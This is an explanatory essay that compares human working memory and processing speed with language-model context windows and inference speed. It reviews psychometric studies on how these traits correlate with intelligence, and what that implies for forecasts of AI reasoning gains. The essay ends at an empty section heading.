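# What human research on working memory and processing speed implies for AI capability forecasts

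## What do "memory" and "speed" mean in people and in AI systems?

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind while using it, like the carried digit in a long addition. Processing speed is how fast a person completes simple mental tasks, such as pressing a button when a light comes on. People who do well on tests of either tend to do well on intelligence tests too.

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have two properties that sound like human working memory and processing speed. The context window is the most text a model can take into account at once. Inference speed is how quickly a trained model produces text for one user. Both have increased greatly since 2022.

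Because memory and speed are associated with intelligence in people, and both are growing fast in machines, a forecaster might expect machine reasoning to improve too. A cautious forecast would predict only some improvement, and a bolder one would predict improvement in proportion to the growth in memory and speed. The human evidence is relevant to either forecast only if a context window is something like working memory and tokens per second are something like mental speed.

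Many people already compare an AI model's context window to human working memory. IBM's introductory guide, *What is a context window?*, says the window "can be thought of as the equivalent of its working memory", and adds that a larger one generally brings greater accuracy and fewer hallucinations. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, also uses the phrase "working memory" in its developer guide, *Context windows*. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed a score for artificial general intelligence based on ten human abilities, with working memory and speed each worth one tenth. In November 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) went further and assigned a machine's working memory and speed to its "fluid" component, which also covers reasoning about new problems. According to *Definitional alignment before capability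 alignment* (2026), it is still an open question whether tests adapted from human ones measure the same property in a machine, and validating the tests on humans cannot answer it.

### How psychologists measure intelligence

An intelligence test is a battery of short tests, such as vocabulary, arithmetic, pattern puzzles, recall of digits and timed symbol matching. Researchers give the battery to a large sample of people and look at which scores rise and fall together. The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1. At r = 0, a straight line is no help in predicting one score from the other, and at r = 1 it predicts perfectly. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in one score that the other explains statistically, though it doesn't necessarily cause that variance. If r = 0.5, then r² = 0.25, so scores on one test explain a quarter of the variance in scores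 on the other.

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average, and variance is its square. Most IQ tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A correlation can be used to predict how many standard deviations someone is from the average on one measure, given their distance on another. If memory span and IQ correlate at 0.5, the best guess for someone one standard deviation above average on span is half a standard deviation above average on IQ, or 107.5. Both distances are measured relative to how much people differ from one another.

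Any single test also picks up noise, such as the effects of a bad night's sleep or a lucky guess, and noise lowers correlations. Suppose two abilities have a true correlation of 0.7, and each test has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variance in its scores is real and the rest is error. The observed correlation will then be 0.7 × √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.49. To correct for this, researchers give several tests of each ability and estimate a latent variable, an ability inferred from what the tests share. Correlations between latent variables therefore tend to be higher than correlations between single tests, sometimes much higher, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing studies.

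The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively. General intelligence, or g, is the statistical factor that captures this tendency. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, a chapter for the OECD, Kyllonen attributes 30–70% of the variance between people in any test score to g, which implies a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.84 between a test and the factor. Researchers still disagree about what g is. John Horn, a leading theorist in the field, thought it was a statistical abstraction with no mechanism in the brain behind it. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* quotes John Carroll, who championed g, as allowing that it might be a "mathematical artifact".

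Fluid intelligence, or Gf, is the ability to solve new problems by reasoning. The classic test is Raven's matrices, in which a person sees a grid of figures with one missing, works out the rule behind the rows and columns, and picks the figure that completes the grid. Kyllonen judges Gf to be identical or nearly identical to g, the general factor of intelligence. Gf is the human ability closest to what AI forecasters mean by reasoning.

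The most widely used classification of these abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll scheme. *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* (Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues, 2026) used it to sort the tests in 122 published batteries. Its version has g at the top, 17 broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom. Fluid reasoning, short-term working memory and processing speed are three separate broad abilities. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* notes that Carroll had classified working memory capacity as a narrow ability before it was moved to the broad level.

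Niileksela and colleagues use this map to classify tests, and say explicitly that it does not explain why mathematical skills develop. Its separate entry for working memory doesn't show whether reasoning depends on working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the same map more like a list of the mind's parts, and compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest component. That analogy may be right, but the correlations behind the map don't establish it.

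### Tests of working memory

Digit span is the oldest and simplest test. An examiner reads out digits at one per second, and the person repeats them. *Beyond vascularization*, a study of aerobic fitness and memory, describes a version in which the list grows until the person fails twice in a row, and the score is the most digits the person repeats correctly. In a second round, the person repeats the digits in reverse, so 5 2 9 becomes 9 2 5. Kyllonen points out that the two rounds seem to draw on different abilities. Only the backward round makes people store and process information at the same time, which is what working memory means.

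A complex span task increases that double demand. The person sees "(4 × 2) − 3 = 5?", answers yes, sees the letter K, checks another equation, sees the letter R, and after perhaps five rounds has to recall all the letters in order. Checking the equations keeps the person from repeating the letters to themselves.

The n-back task tests updating. Letters appear one at a time, and the person presses a key whenever the current letter matches the one n places earlier. In a 2-back run of T, K, T, R, K, R, the person should press at the second T and the second R. The second K can draw a mistaken press, but it doesn't count as a match because the first K was three places back.

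Most adults can repeat only about seven digits, a figure that George Miller made famous in 1956. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, cite an older meta-analysis in which the average span was 7.7 digits, 5.5 words and 3.4 nonsense syllables. People can repeat more items when they can group them into chunks, which are sets of items they already know as a unit. The string 911 007 101 123 has twelve digits, but only four chunks for someone who recognises the groups. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argued that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reviews later experiments in which people who were prevented from silently rehearsing the items recalled about three chunks, regardless of the length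 of the list or the size of the chunks.

### Tests of mental speed

Choice reaction time is how long a person takes to respond correctly to one of several possible signals. The psychologist Arthur Jensen built a box to measure it, with a "home" button and eight more buttons in a semicircle, each with its own light. The person holds down the home button, hears a warning tone, sees one light come on, lets go and presses the button beside that light. The time from light to release is supposed to measure the decision, and the time from release to press is supposed to measure the movement. These times don't fully separate the decision from the movement, because people can let go before they have decided.

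Inspection time measures processing speed in a way that doesn't depend on how fast a person can move their hand. Two vertical lines, one plainly longer, appear for a few hundredths of a second before another figure covers them. The person then says which line was longer, taking as long as they like to answer. The score is the shortest exposure at which they still get a fixed share of answers right, such as 80%. Other speed tests are clerical, such as crossing out every copy of a symbol on a page while being timed.

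Raw reaction time reflects both ability and caution, since a careful person responds more slowly than a hasty one of equal ability. Kyllonen gives this trade-off as one reason the nature of the speed factor is so hard to settle. One remedy is to fit a model of quick decisions in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. The drift rate is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the right answer. The height of the threshold reflects caution, and a separate term covers the time spent seeing and moving.

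The questions on speed tests are easy enough that nearly everyone would eventually get them right, so the tests distinguish people by how long they take. Kyllonen found it hard to imagine such tests being much use for measuring AI, and expected them to add little information about its abilities.

### Context windows and tokens per second

Language models work on tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a short phrase. IBM gives the example of "amoral", which becomes two tokens, "a" and "moral". At IBM's rough rate of 1.5 tokens per word, a window of 200,000 tokens holds about 130,000 words, roughly the length of a long novel. The user's messages share that window with the operator's hidden instructions, any documents the software has fetched and the model's own reply. What the model learned in training is stored outside the window, in the model's weights,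 which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* calls this parametric memory.

A span score measures how much of a list a person correctly recalls once it is out of sight, whereas a context window is a specification of how much text a model will accept. That text stays available to the model word for word. A closer match to a span is the effective context length, which is the input length up to which a model still reaches a set accuracy. It can be much shorter than the window, and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot.

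Hendrycks and colleagues use both senses of memory in the same paper. They describe massive context windows as working memory in their discussion, but in a typical working-memory item from their test battery, the model must take the list 10, 20, 30, append 40 and reverse it. That task would fit in any chatbot's context window. They count improvements in handling long documents under reading and writing instead.

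Inference speed is different from throughput. Suppose a server answers 50 people at once and sends each of them 40 tokens per second. The inference speed is 40 tokens per second, and the throughput is 2,000 tokens per second. An operator can often raise throughput by serving more users at once, but each user may then wait longer. A headline about a faster system could therefore be referring to either measure.

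Test-time compute is the computation that a trained model uses on one question, and it is different from both the model's speed and the size of its context window. Many models use some of it to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes 100 seconds at 100 tokens per second and 50 seconds at 200, but there is no reason for the faster answer to be any better. Higher speed can improve reasoning only if someone uses the saved time for more of it. Anthropic counts Claude's thinking tokens towards the context window limit, so a small window can cut a long chain of thought short.

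Memory and speed are also related differently in people and in language models. An old finding is that people can hold more items in memory when the items are of a kind they can search through quickly, such as digits. This would mean that working memory holds about as much as a person can search in a quarter of a second. Uittenhove and Vergauwe tested this across verbal and visual material and found no evidence of a general law, though oddities in their speed measure kept them from a firm conclusion. Language models, by contrast, tend to produce output more slowly as the context fills up because, IBM explains, each new token must be compared with every earlier one.

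### What a gain "in proportion" would be

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output for a one per cent change in an input. If it stays constant, the output y depends on the input x as y = k·xᴱ, where k is a constant and E is the elasticity. An elasticity of one means the gain is proportional, so doubling the input doubles the output. With an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the input raises the output by 41%, and with an elasticity of 0.1, it raises the output by only 7%.

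The gap between these elasticities becomes very large when the input grows as much as context windows have. By IBM's figures, they went from 4,096 tokens in the model that launched ChatGPT to 2 million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by October 2024, which is a factor of nearly 490. An elasticity of one would imply reasoning nearly 490 times as good, while an elasticity of 0.1 would imply reasoning not quite twice as good.

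Doubling a number of tokens or seconds is meaningful because both scales have a true zero, which IQ lacks. An IQ score gives a person's rank among other people, converted to a scale that psychologists centred on 100 by convention. Someone with an IQ of 140 has outscored more than 99% of people, and someone with an IQ of 70 only about 2%, but these scores don't make the first person twice as intelligent as the second. If the convention were an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same two people would have scored 767 and 300, a ratio of about 2.6.

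A forecaster who wants an elasticity for reasoning has to pick some other output, and the choice can determine the result. If a model goes from solving 90% of a set of problems to solving 99% while its context window doubles, the elasticity is 0.14 for accuracy, which rises by a tenth, and −3.3 for errors, which fall by nine tenths.

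## How closely is working memory related to intelligence, and why?

Psychologists agree that people with larger working memories tend to reason better, but they have argued since 1990 about how close the relationship is. Published correlations range from below 0.5 to 0.9. At the low end, a person's memory score gives only a rough idea of how well they reason, while at the high end, memory tests measure almost the same thing as reasoning tests.

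### How large is the correlation?

The earliest estimates of the correlation between working memory and reasoning were the highest. *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?* (Kyllonen and Christal, 1990) reported four studies, with 723, 412, 415 and 594 people, in which latent variables for the two correlated at 0.80 to 0.90. One of the memory tasks, described in Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning*, shows people a few letters, such as H, N, C, and then an instruction, such as "add 4". The answer is L, R, G. Moving a letter four places along the alphabet is easy, but it is hard to remember L while working out R, and then to remember both while working out G.

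Even so, reasoning was more closely related to general knowledge, while working memory was more closely related to processing speed, which would be odd if they were the same ability. The letter task may also involve some reasoning, since people have to transform the letters as well as remember them, and this overlap would raise the correlation between working memory and reasoning.

Ackerman, Beier and Boyle pooled 86 samples in *Working Memory and Intelligence* (2005) and found an average correlation of 0.479 between working memory and g. This was well below earlier estimates and far too low for the two to be the same thing. Two teams replied that year. Kane, Hambrick and Conway reanalysed 14 data sets covering more than 3,100 young adults and found a median correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning. Oberauer, Schulze and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.85.

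Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in intelligence that working memory explains, which is 23% at 0.479 and 52% at 0.72. On a scale like IQ, the best guess for someone one standard deviation above average in working memory would be 107 with the lower correlation and 111 with the higher one. Many people would score far from either guess. Among people with the same working memory, the standard deviation of intelligence scores would still be about 13 points with the lower correlation and 10 with the higher one, compared with 15 in the whole population.

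### Where the gap comes from

To correct a correlation for noise in the tests, psychologists divide it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

For *Which "working memory" are we talking about?*, Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2024) tested 1,272 people aged 18 to 39, recruited from five American universities and the Cleveland area. One test was symmetry span, a complex span task in which people judge whether patterns are symmetrical while remembering the positions of red squares in a grid. It had a reliability of 0.74, Raven's matrices had a reliability of 0.76, and the two correlated at 0.40. Corrected for measurement error, the correlation is 0.40 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.76) = 0.53.

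The 0.479 is already corrected for this kind of noise, because Ackerman and colleagues averaged correlations between "true-score estimates". Something else must explain why it is lower than the 0.72.

Most of the difference probably comes from skills that matter for only one test. Some people are good at remembering positions in a grid but no better than average at remembering letters. They do well on symmetry span every time they take it, so this skill is treated as real ability in the reliability figure, and the correction doesn't remove it. A latent variable includes only what several tests share, so it excludes both skills specific to one test and random error.

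Data from Burgoyne and colleagues show both steps in a single sample. They gave people three complex span tests and four reasoning tests. Across the twelve pairings of a span test with a reasoning test, the average correlation is 0.29, or 0.41 after correcting each pair for unreliability. The correlation between the two latent variables is 0.66. A reader could therefore report 0.41 or 0.66 for the same people on the same tests, a gap about as large as the one between the two sides in 2005.

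Both numbers are correct. The lower one measures how well a single memory test would predict a single reasoning test if both were free of noise. The higher one measures how closely the underlying abilities are related, assuming that what the tests have in common really is an underlying ability.

The strength of the correlation also depends on which tests are used. *Working memory capacity and fluid abilities* (Little, Lewandowsky and Craig, 2014) reports that the correlations between memory and Raven's matrices in the 2005 meta-analysis ranged from 0.312 to 0.641.

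### Working memory is more than one quantity

Burgoyne and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether complex span tasks and the n-back measure the same thing. Researchers treat both as measures of working memory, but psychologists who study differences between people usually use complex spans, while neuroscientists usually use the n-back because its steady timing suits brain scanners.

Complex span and n-back tests correlated at only 0.25 on average. With latent variables the correlation rose to 0.45, so the two abilities shared about 20% of their variance. Each correlated much more strongly with fluid intelligence (0.66 for complex span and 0.74 for n-back) than with the other. Together they explained 68% of the variance in fluid intelligence, more than either did alone. With a wider set of tasks, including one in which people kept separate counts of high, medium and low tones, the two groups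 of tasks correlated at 0.57 and jointly explained 80% of the variance in fluid intelligence.

Earlier evidence was mixed. Burgoyne and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Redick and Lindsey that found a correlation of 0.20 across 20 studies and 2,178 people. They also discuss a study of 96 people in which Schmiedek and colleagues found a latent correlation of 0.96 between complex span and updating tasks, but they object that a single spatial test dominated the complex span factor. Wilhelm, Hildebrandt and Oberauer (2013), in *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?*, tested 270 people and also found support for a general working memory factor behind several kinds of task. However, their version of the n-back was more like a span test than the usual version is, because people had to recall items rather than only recognise a match.

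The 0.45 correlation may be somewhat too low. Burgoyne and colleagues used only two n-back tests with the same format, so their shared factor probably includes some skill at the n-back itself. The wider set of tasks reduces this problem, but its correlation of 0.57 is still far below one. How closely intelligence tracks "working memory" depends on which test is used.

### Storage capacity

The most obvious explanation for the link is that reasoning uses working memory. Solving an unfamiliar problem requires keeping track of goals, guesses and half-finished results, and a person who can hold four of these at once has an advantage over one who can hold three. Psychologists call this the capacity hypothesis.

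It grew out of a 1990 analysis of Raven's matrices by Carpenter, Just and Shell, which Little and colleagues describe in detail. Each matrix follows one or more rules. In a fairly easy matrix, the number of dots might increase from left to right, while each row also contains one, two and three triangles in some order. The solver has to find the rule for the dots and remember it while looking for the rule for the triangles. Carpenter and colleagues counted the rules a solver must apply in each matrix, counting repeats separately, and called these rule tokens. The number of tokens explained 57% of the variance across matrices in how often people solved them.

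Carpenter and colleagues also wrote two computer programs that solved matrices. FAIRAVEN matched the median test-taker, and BETTERAVEN matched the very best. BETTERAVEN had more memory, better control processes, and a type of rule that FAIRAVEN lacked. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a larger memory alone would have improved FAIRAVEN.

Other researchers have measured storage more directly, for example by briefly showing people coloured squares and then asking whether one has changed. *Working memory and fluid intelligence* (Unsworth, Fukuda and colleagues, 2014) reviews this work. The number of items a person can hold, typically about four, correlates with both complex span and fluid intelligence. *The mechanisms of working memory capacity* (Shipstead, Lindsey and colleagues, 2014) found that the best predictors of fluid intelligence were strongly related to primary memory,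 the handful of items a person is actively keeping in mind. But complex span still helps to predict fluid intelligence after researchers control for the number of items a person can hold, so storage explains only part of the link.

People can also fail at a task because they don't use information they have stored. In *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012) studied how people follow complicated instructions for a new task. Some ignore one of the rules while doing the task, even though they can often still state it when asked. How well people coped with complex rules correlated more strongly with fluid intelligence than simple spans, complex spans or visual memory did.

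### Attention control

Many psychologists think complex span tasks predict reasoning because they measure control of attention. On this view, staying focused on the letters helps a person remember them despite the sums, and the same focus helps with a hard puzzle. Randall Engle's *Working Memory Capacity as Executive Attention* makes this case and describes working memory capacity as a general limit on the ability to control attention.

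Part of the evidence comes from tasks that require almost no memory. In the antisaccade task, something flashes on one side of a screen and the person has to look at the other side. In the Stroop task, the person sees a word such as "red" printed in blue and has to name the colour of the ink. People with high complex spans do better at both. Unsworth and colleagues note that attention control is also strongly related to fluid intelligence. But working memory still predicts fluid intelligence after allowing for attention control, just as it does after allowing for storage.

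A more serious problem for the attention theory is that Wilhelm and colleagues found almost no relation between working memory capacity and performance on two well-known tests of handling conflict. One was the flanker task, in which people respond to a central symbol while ignoring misleading ones on either side. Working memory capacity was still very closely related to fluid intelligence. A defender of the theory can answer that the flanker task is a poor measure, because its usual score is the difference between two reaction times, and subtracting one noisy number from another gives a noisier one. That is a fair criticism of the test, but it leaves the theory dependent on tests that researchers have yet to agree on.

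The theory has also become broader. *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, a 2026 review, divides attention control into at least three parts: keeping a goal in mind, resisting interference and letting go of outdated material. A theory with that many parts can fit many findings, which makes it harder to disprove.

### Retrieval from longer-term memory

People can lose track of one thing while thinking about another. In a complex span task, checking a sum may push a letter out of mind, so the person has to search memory for it later. Unsworth and Engle (2007), in *The Nature of Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity*, proposed that these tests measure both the ability to keep items active, which they called primary memory, and the ability to search for items that have slipped from mind, which they called secondary memory.

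If they are right, ordinary memory tests with no distracting second task should predict reasoning well. Mogle, Lovett and colleagues tested this in *What's So Special About Working Memory?* (2008) by giving 383 people tests of reasoning, mental speed and several kinds of memory. Secondary memory was the best predictor of fluid intelligence. Once the researchers controlled for it, working memory did not significantly improve the prediction.

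Unsworth and colleagues review other studies, which found that secondary memory explains only part of the link between working memory and intelligence. By 2014 there were three leading explanations, and none accounted for the whole link. Unsworth and colleagues suspected this was because researchers had never tested all three in the same people. They gave 171 adults many tasks over three sessions, covering storage capacity, attention control, secondary memory, complex span and fluid intelligence.

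All three factors contributed separately to fluid intelligence. When the statistical model included all of them, the link between working memory and fluid intelligence disappeared, both for how many items people remembered in the complex span tasks and for how quickly they dealt with the sums and other distractions.

This is the most complete statistical explanation of the link so far, but 171 people is a small sample for a model with so many parts. The study found that complex span scores add nothing to a prediction that already uses the three factors. Because it was correlational, it can't show that improving any one of the factors would make someone reason better.

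### Binding items into relations

Klaus Oberauer has argued that the important limit is on temporary connections between items, which he calls bindings. To remember a list of words in order, for example, a person has to connect each word to its position. Reasoning also depends on bindings. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* gives the example of "larger than", which has two slots. To think that a mountain is larger than a molehill, a person has to put "mountain" in the first slot and "molehill" in the second. Someone who remembers both words but puts them in the wrong slots will get the comparison backwards.

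Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested the idea with word lists of different lengths. As the lists got longer, people made more errors when asked about a particular word. Nearly all the extra errors were mix-ups with other words from the same list, and people very rarely chose a word that hadn't been there. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of which word went where.

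Those experiments concern memory, so they don't show whether bindings explain intelligence. *Which working memory functions predict intelligence* (2008) compared different memory functions as predictors of intelligence. Its results fitted poorly with both the attention theory and the view of working memory as a device for storing and processing. They fitted better with the view of it as a system for building relations. Wilhelm and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the very strong correlation they found between working memory and fluid intelligence.

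Some evidence also comes from changing the reasoning test itself. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* describes an experiment in which people could deal with each rule of a puzzle separately. Even people with low IQs could then manage the test, which suggests that combining the rules was the hard part. Supporters of the binding theory still disagree about whether the difficulty starts with combining or earlier, with holding the simple relations steady in mind.

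### Letting go of outdated information

Shipstead, Harrison and Engle proposed in 2016 that two abilities connect memory tests with reasoning. One is maintenance, which means keeping hold of information that is still useful, and the other is disengagement, which means letting go of information that isn't. Suppose someone working on a matrix problem guesses that the shapes rotate, then checks the next row and finds that they don't. If the idea keeps coming back, they will waste time on it and may miss the right rule.

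Doing well on the n-back depends heavily on forgetting old letters. In a three-back test, a person needs only the last few. Burgoyne and colleagues explain that someone who hasn't forgotten the earlier ones may press the key when the current letter matches one from six places back. Shipstead and colleagues found that people with lower fluid intelligence made more of these false alarms, and that the relationship grew stronger the further back the matching letter was. A simple shortage of storage doesn't explain this very well, because the mistake comes from remembering a letter for too long.

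If disengagement is especially important for reasoning, the n-back should predict fluid intelligence better than complex span does. Burgoyne and colleagues found that it did (0.74 against 0.66). The difference was statistically significant in their sample of 1,272 people, but it wasn't large, and they didn't measure disengagement separately. They acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out the binding theory either, since forgetting an old letter could also mean breaking an old binding.

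By contrast, Frischkorn and colleagues concluded from a 2022 study of 111 young adults that updating itself had no relation to fluid intelligence. They compared memory tasks that required updating with similar tasks that didn't. Burgoyne and colleagues argue that the comparison was too weak to show anything. On two of the tasks without updating, people got 91% and 95% right, which left little room for differences between them.

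Engle's position has changed. In *Working Memory and Executive Attention*, a later look back at the attention theory, he argues that working memory tasks mainly measure maintenance and fluid intelligence tests mainly measure disengagement. The article also lists some earlier conclusions that now appear to be wrong.

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory explains why scores on mental tests correlate without assuming a single underlying ability. Every test uses a mixture of processes. Some handle a specific kind of material, such as words or shapes, and others are general, such as directing attention. Two tests correlate to the extent that they use the same processes. Complex span and matrix tests correlate strongly because both rely heavily on the general processes. In this theory, g is a summary of the overlap among all the tests.

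The theory fits both the finding that complex span and n-back each predict a different part of fluid intelligence and the three factors in the 2014 study. But overlap can explain almost any pattern of correlations after the fact. To make a firm prediction, a researcher would first have to say which processes each test uses and how much it relies on each.

### Do harder puzzles depend more on memory?

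The capacity hypothesis seems simple to test. Nearly everyone can hold one rule in mind, so a larger memory shouldn't help much with a matrix that has one rule token, but it should help a great deal with a matrix that has four. If storage limits reasoning, the correlation between people's memory scores and whether they solve a given matrix should rise with the number of rule tokens in it.

The correlation between working memory and performance on matrix problems usually doesn't increase with the number of tokens in the matrix. Little and colleagues report that Wiley and colleagues found correlations of 0.25, 0.24, 0.33 and 0.21 between operation span, the complex span task with sums, and performance on matrices with one, two, three and four tokens. Several other teams also found no increase, and some concluded that attention, which every matrix requires, must matter more than storage.

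Little and colleagues suspected that a single memory test was too noisy to show the correlation rising with difficulty. They gave 126 people four memory tasks and combined the scores, which correlated at 0.56 with overall scores on Raven's matrices. This time the correlation rose with difficulty, and memory helped more on matrices with more tokens. When they used operation span alone, the overall correlation fell to 0.36 and the rise with difficulty was no longer statistically significant.

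That result has remained an exception. Burgoyne, Hambrick and Altmann (2019), in *Is working memory capacity a causal factor in fluid intelligence?*, repeated the test and found no increase. Đokić, Koso-Drljević and Bilalić (2025), in *Past reflections, present insights*, reviewed the earlier studies and found that most did not support the capacity hypothesis. They then tested 543 people on three complex span tasks and Raven's matrices, sorting the matrices by difficulty and by number of tokens, and also using latent variables to account for noise. None of these methods supported the hypothesis.

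This evidence against storage is weaker than it looks because the test has a flaw. Smoleń and Chuderski (2015), in *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items and their correlations*, pointed out that a puzzle can't correlate with anything if everyone solves it or no one does. Correlations are therefore likely to rise and then fall as puzzles get harder, whatever makes people succeed.

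Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands*, took the argument further. They simulated people whose reasoning really did depend on storage, and checked whether the correlation rose. In the simplest version, the chance of solving a matrix is

P = γ + (1 − γ) × e^(α(θ − β)) ÷ (1 + e^(α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's ability, which is their memory capacity plus the effect of everything else, such as motivation. β is the number of rule tokens in the matrix. α controls how sharply the chance of success rises when ability exceeds demand. γ is the chance of guessing correctly, which is one in eight because Raven's matrices offer eight answers.

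The table shows how often each of two people, with abilities of 2 and 3, would solve matrices of different sizes if α were 2.

| Rule tokens | Ability of 2 | Ability of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 56% | 90% |
| 3 | 23% | 56% |
| 4 | 14% | 23% |

The extra unit of ability makes a big difference for matrices with two or three tokens. It makes only a small difference for matrices with one token, which both people usually solve, and those with four, which both usually fail. Frischkorn and Oberauer simulated three versions of the capacity hypothesis 12,000 times each and found the same pattern, with the correlation highest when a matrix's demand matched the sample's average capacity. The correlation could rise, fall or stay flat as the number of tokens increased, depending on the sample and the version of the hypothesis.

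A correlation that stays flat as difficulty increases is therefore no evidence against the capacity hypothesis. This also seems to apply to the 2025 results, despite their larger sample and better statistics, because more precise measurement doesn't help if the theory never predicted an increase. The one positive result isn't evidence for the hypothesis either. Little and colleagues ran a simulation with no storage limit, and the correlation still rose with difficulty whenever the overall correlation was high enough.

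The item-level studies do little to settle the capacity hypothesis, which remains plausible but unproven. Frischkorn and Oberauer recommend experiments that change one mental process at a time, and training studies are one attempt to do so.

### What would happen if only storage grew?

None of these studies increased anyone's memory capacity, but each explanation implies something about what would happen if a person could store more and nothing else changed.

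The capacity hypothesis offers the most hope that extra storage would help, but even under this hypothesis the gains run out. In the formula above, a person with an ability of 3 solves 23% of four-token matrices. If extra storage doubled that ability to 6, they would solve 98%. Doubling it again to 12 would add less than two percentage points, because the person could already hold everything the puzzle required. Storage beyond that point would help only with problems that have more parts to keep in mind.

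If Unsworth and colleagues are right that three factors together explain the link between working memory and reasoning, a larger store would improve reasoning through one of them without changing the other two. It might also reduce the need for retrieval, since people would lose track of fewer items. Under process overlap theory, the benefit would vary by task. It would be largest where people fail because they can't hold enough information at once, and close to zero where they fail for other reasons.

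The remaining theories give less reason to expect that a bigger store would improve reasoning. If complex span tasks predict reasoning because they measure attention, a bigger store would do little for someone who is easily distracted, and the extra items could distract them further. The binding theory suggests that storing more items would also help little. Oberauer's volunteers remembered which words were on the long lists but needed a better record of where each one belonged.

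If the disengagement theory is right, more storage could even make reasoning worse, because a person who has trouble dropping wrong ideas would have room to keep more of them.

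## How closely is processing speed related to intelligence, and why?

People who react quickly tend to score higher on intelligence tests, but reaction time predicts reasoning less well than working memory does. The best-known estimate comes from Deary, Der and Ford (2001), who tested 900 people aged about 56 in the Glasgow area. In the simple reaction time task, people pressed a button whenever a zero appeared on a screen. In the four-choice task, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit shown. Scores on the Alice Heim 4, a test of verbal and numerical reasoning, correlated at −0.31 with simple reaction time and −0.49 with four-choice reaction time. The correlations are negative because people with higher scores tended to have shorter reaction times.

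### How large is the correlation?

*The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age* (Der and Deary, 2017) reports results for 2,196 people from the same area, including the original group at 69. The correlation between four-choice reaction time and reasoning was −0.44 at age 30, −0.47 at 50 and −0.53 at 69. The 50-year-olds took 623 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 93. The best guess for a 50-year-old who took 530 milliseconds, one standard deviation faster, is therefore a reasoning score 0.47 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of about 107.

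When Der and Deary pooled the three age groups, the correlation was −0.58, stronger than in any single group. Older people are slower and score lower, so mixing ages creates some correlation that doesn't come from differences between people of the same age.

Most other estimates are lower. Sheppard and Vernon (2008) reviewed 172 studies with 53,542 people. Der and Deary give the review's average correlation between reaction time and g as −0.26, across 112 samples. Many of the samples were small, and many of the studies included students, who differ less in ability than the general population, which lowers correlations. A 2001 meta-analysis by Grudnik and Kranzler found an average correlation of −0.30 between intelligence and inspection time, the shortest glimpse a person needs to judge which of two lines is longer. The correlation was −0.51 after correcting for measurement error and other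 statistical distortions.

Latent variables give a fairer comparison with working memory. In *Modeling Mental Speed*, Schmitz and Wilhelm (2016) gave 200 people nine speed tasks, several working memory tasks and a reasoning test. Speed correlated at 0.43 with fluid intelligence and at 0.62 with working memory. Speed explained 18% of the variance in fluid intelligence, compared with 52% for working memory based on Kane and colleagues' figure. The 0.43 may be somewhat low because Schmitz and Wilhelm measured reasoning with only one test and their volunteers were unusually well educated.

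Correlations also tend to be stronger when people have more options to choose from. Sheppard and Vernon's averages run from −0.22 for simple reaction time to −0.40 with eight choices. Some of this difference is due to noise, because simple reaction times vary more from one session to the next. In the Glasgow data, correcting for the reliability of each test changes the correlation for simple reaction time from −0.31 to about −0.40, and for choice reaction time from −0.49 to about −0.53. A smaller gap remains, so intelligence seems more closely related to choosing a response than to noticing a signal and moving a finger.

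### Time limits on intelligence tests

The Alice Heim 4 allows ten minutes for 65 questions, or about nine seconds each. On a test like that, quick people score higher partly because they reach more of the questions. Suppose two people each answer 80% of questions correctly, so both would get 32 out of 40 right with no time limit. With a 20-minute limit, a person who takes 30 seconds per question still finishes and gets 32 right, but one who takes 40 seconds answers only 30 questions and gets 24 right.

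Der and Deary acknowledge this problem with their own test. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* found correlations of −0.17 to −0.36 between reaction-time factors and fluid intelligence, and notes that time limits on the reasoning tests may have made even these too strong. But time limits are unlikely to explain the whole relationship, because speed still correlated at 0.43 with a reasoning test that Schmitz and Wilhelm describe as largely self-paced.

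Reasoning also correlates more strongly with working memory when the reasoning test is more rushed, as Adam Chuderski reported in 2013. The title of a 2015 follow-up described a broad working memory factor as "virtually isomorphic to fluid intelligence tested under time pressure", meaning the two were almost indistinguishable. One likely reason is that people with plenty of time can recover from a slip. Someone who forgets a rule halfway through a matrix can work it out again, but in a rushed test that leaves less time for other questions. Some of the very high correlations between working memory and reasoning may therefore depend on how long people had for the reasoning test.

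### A faster nervous system

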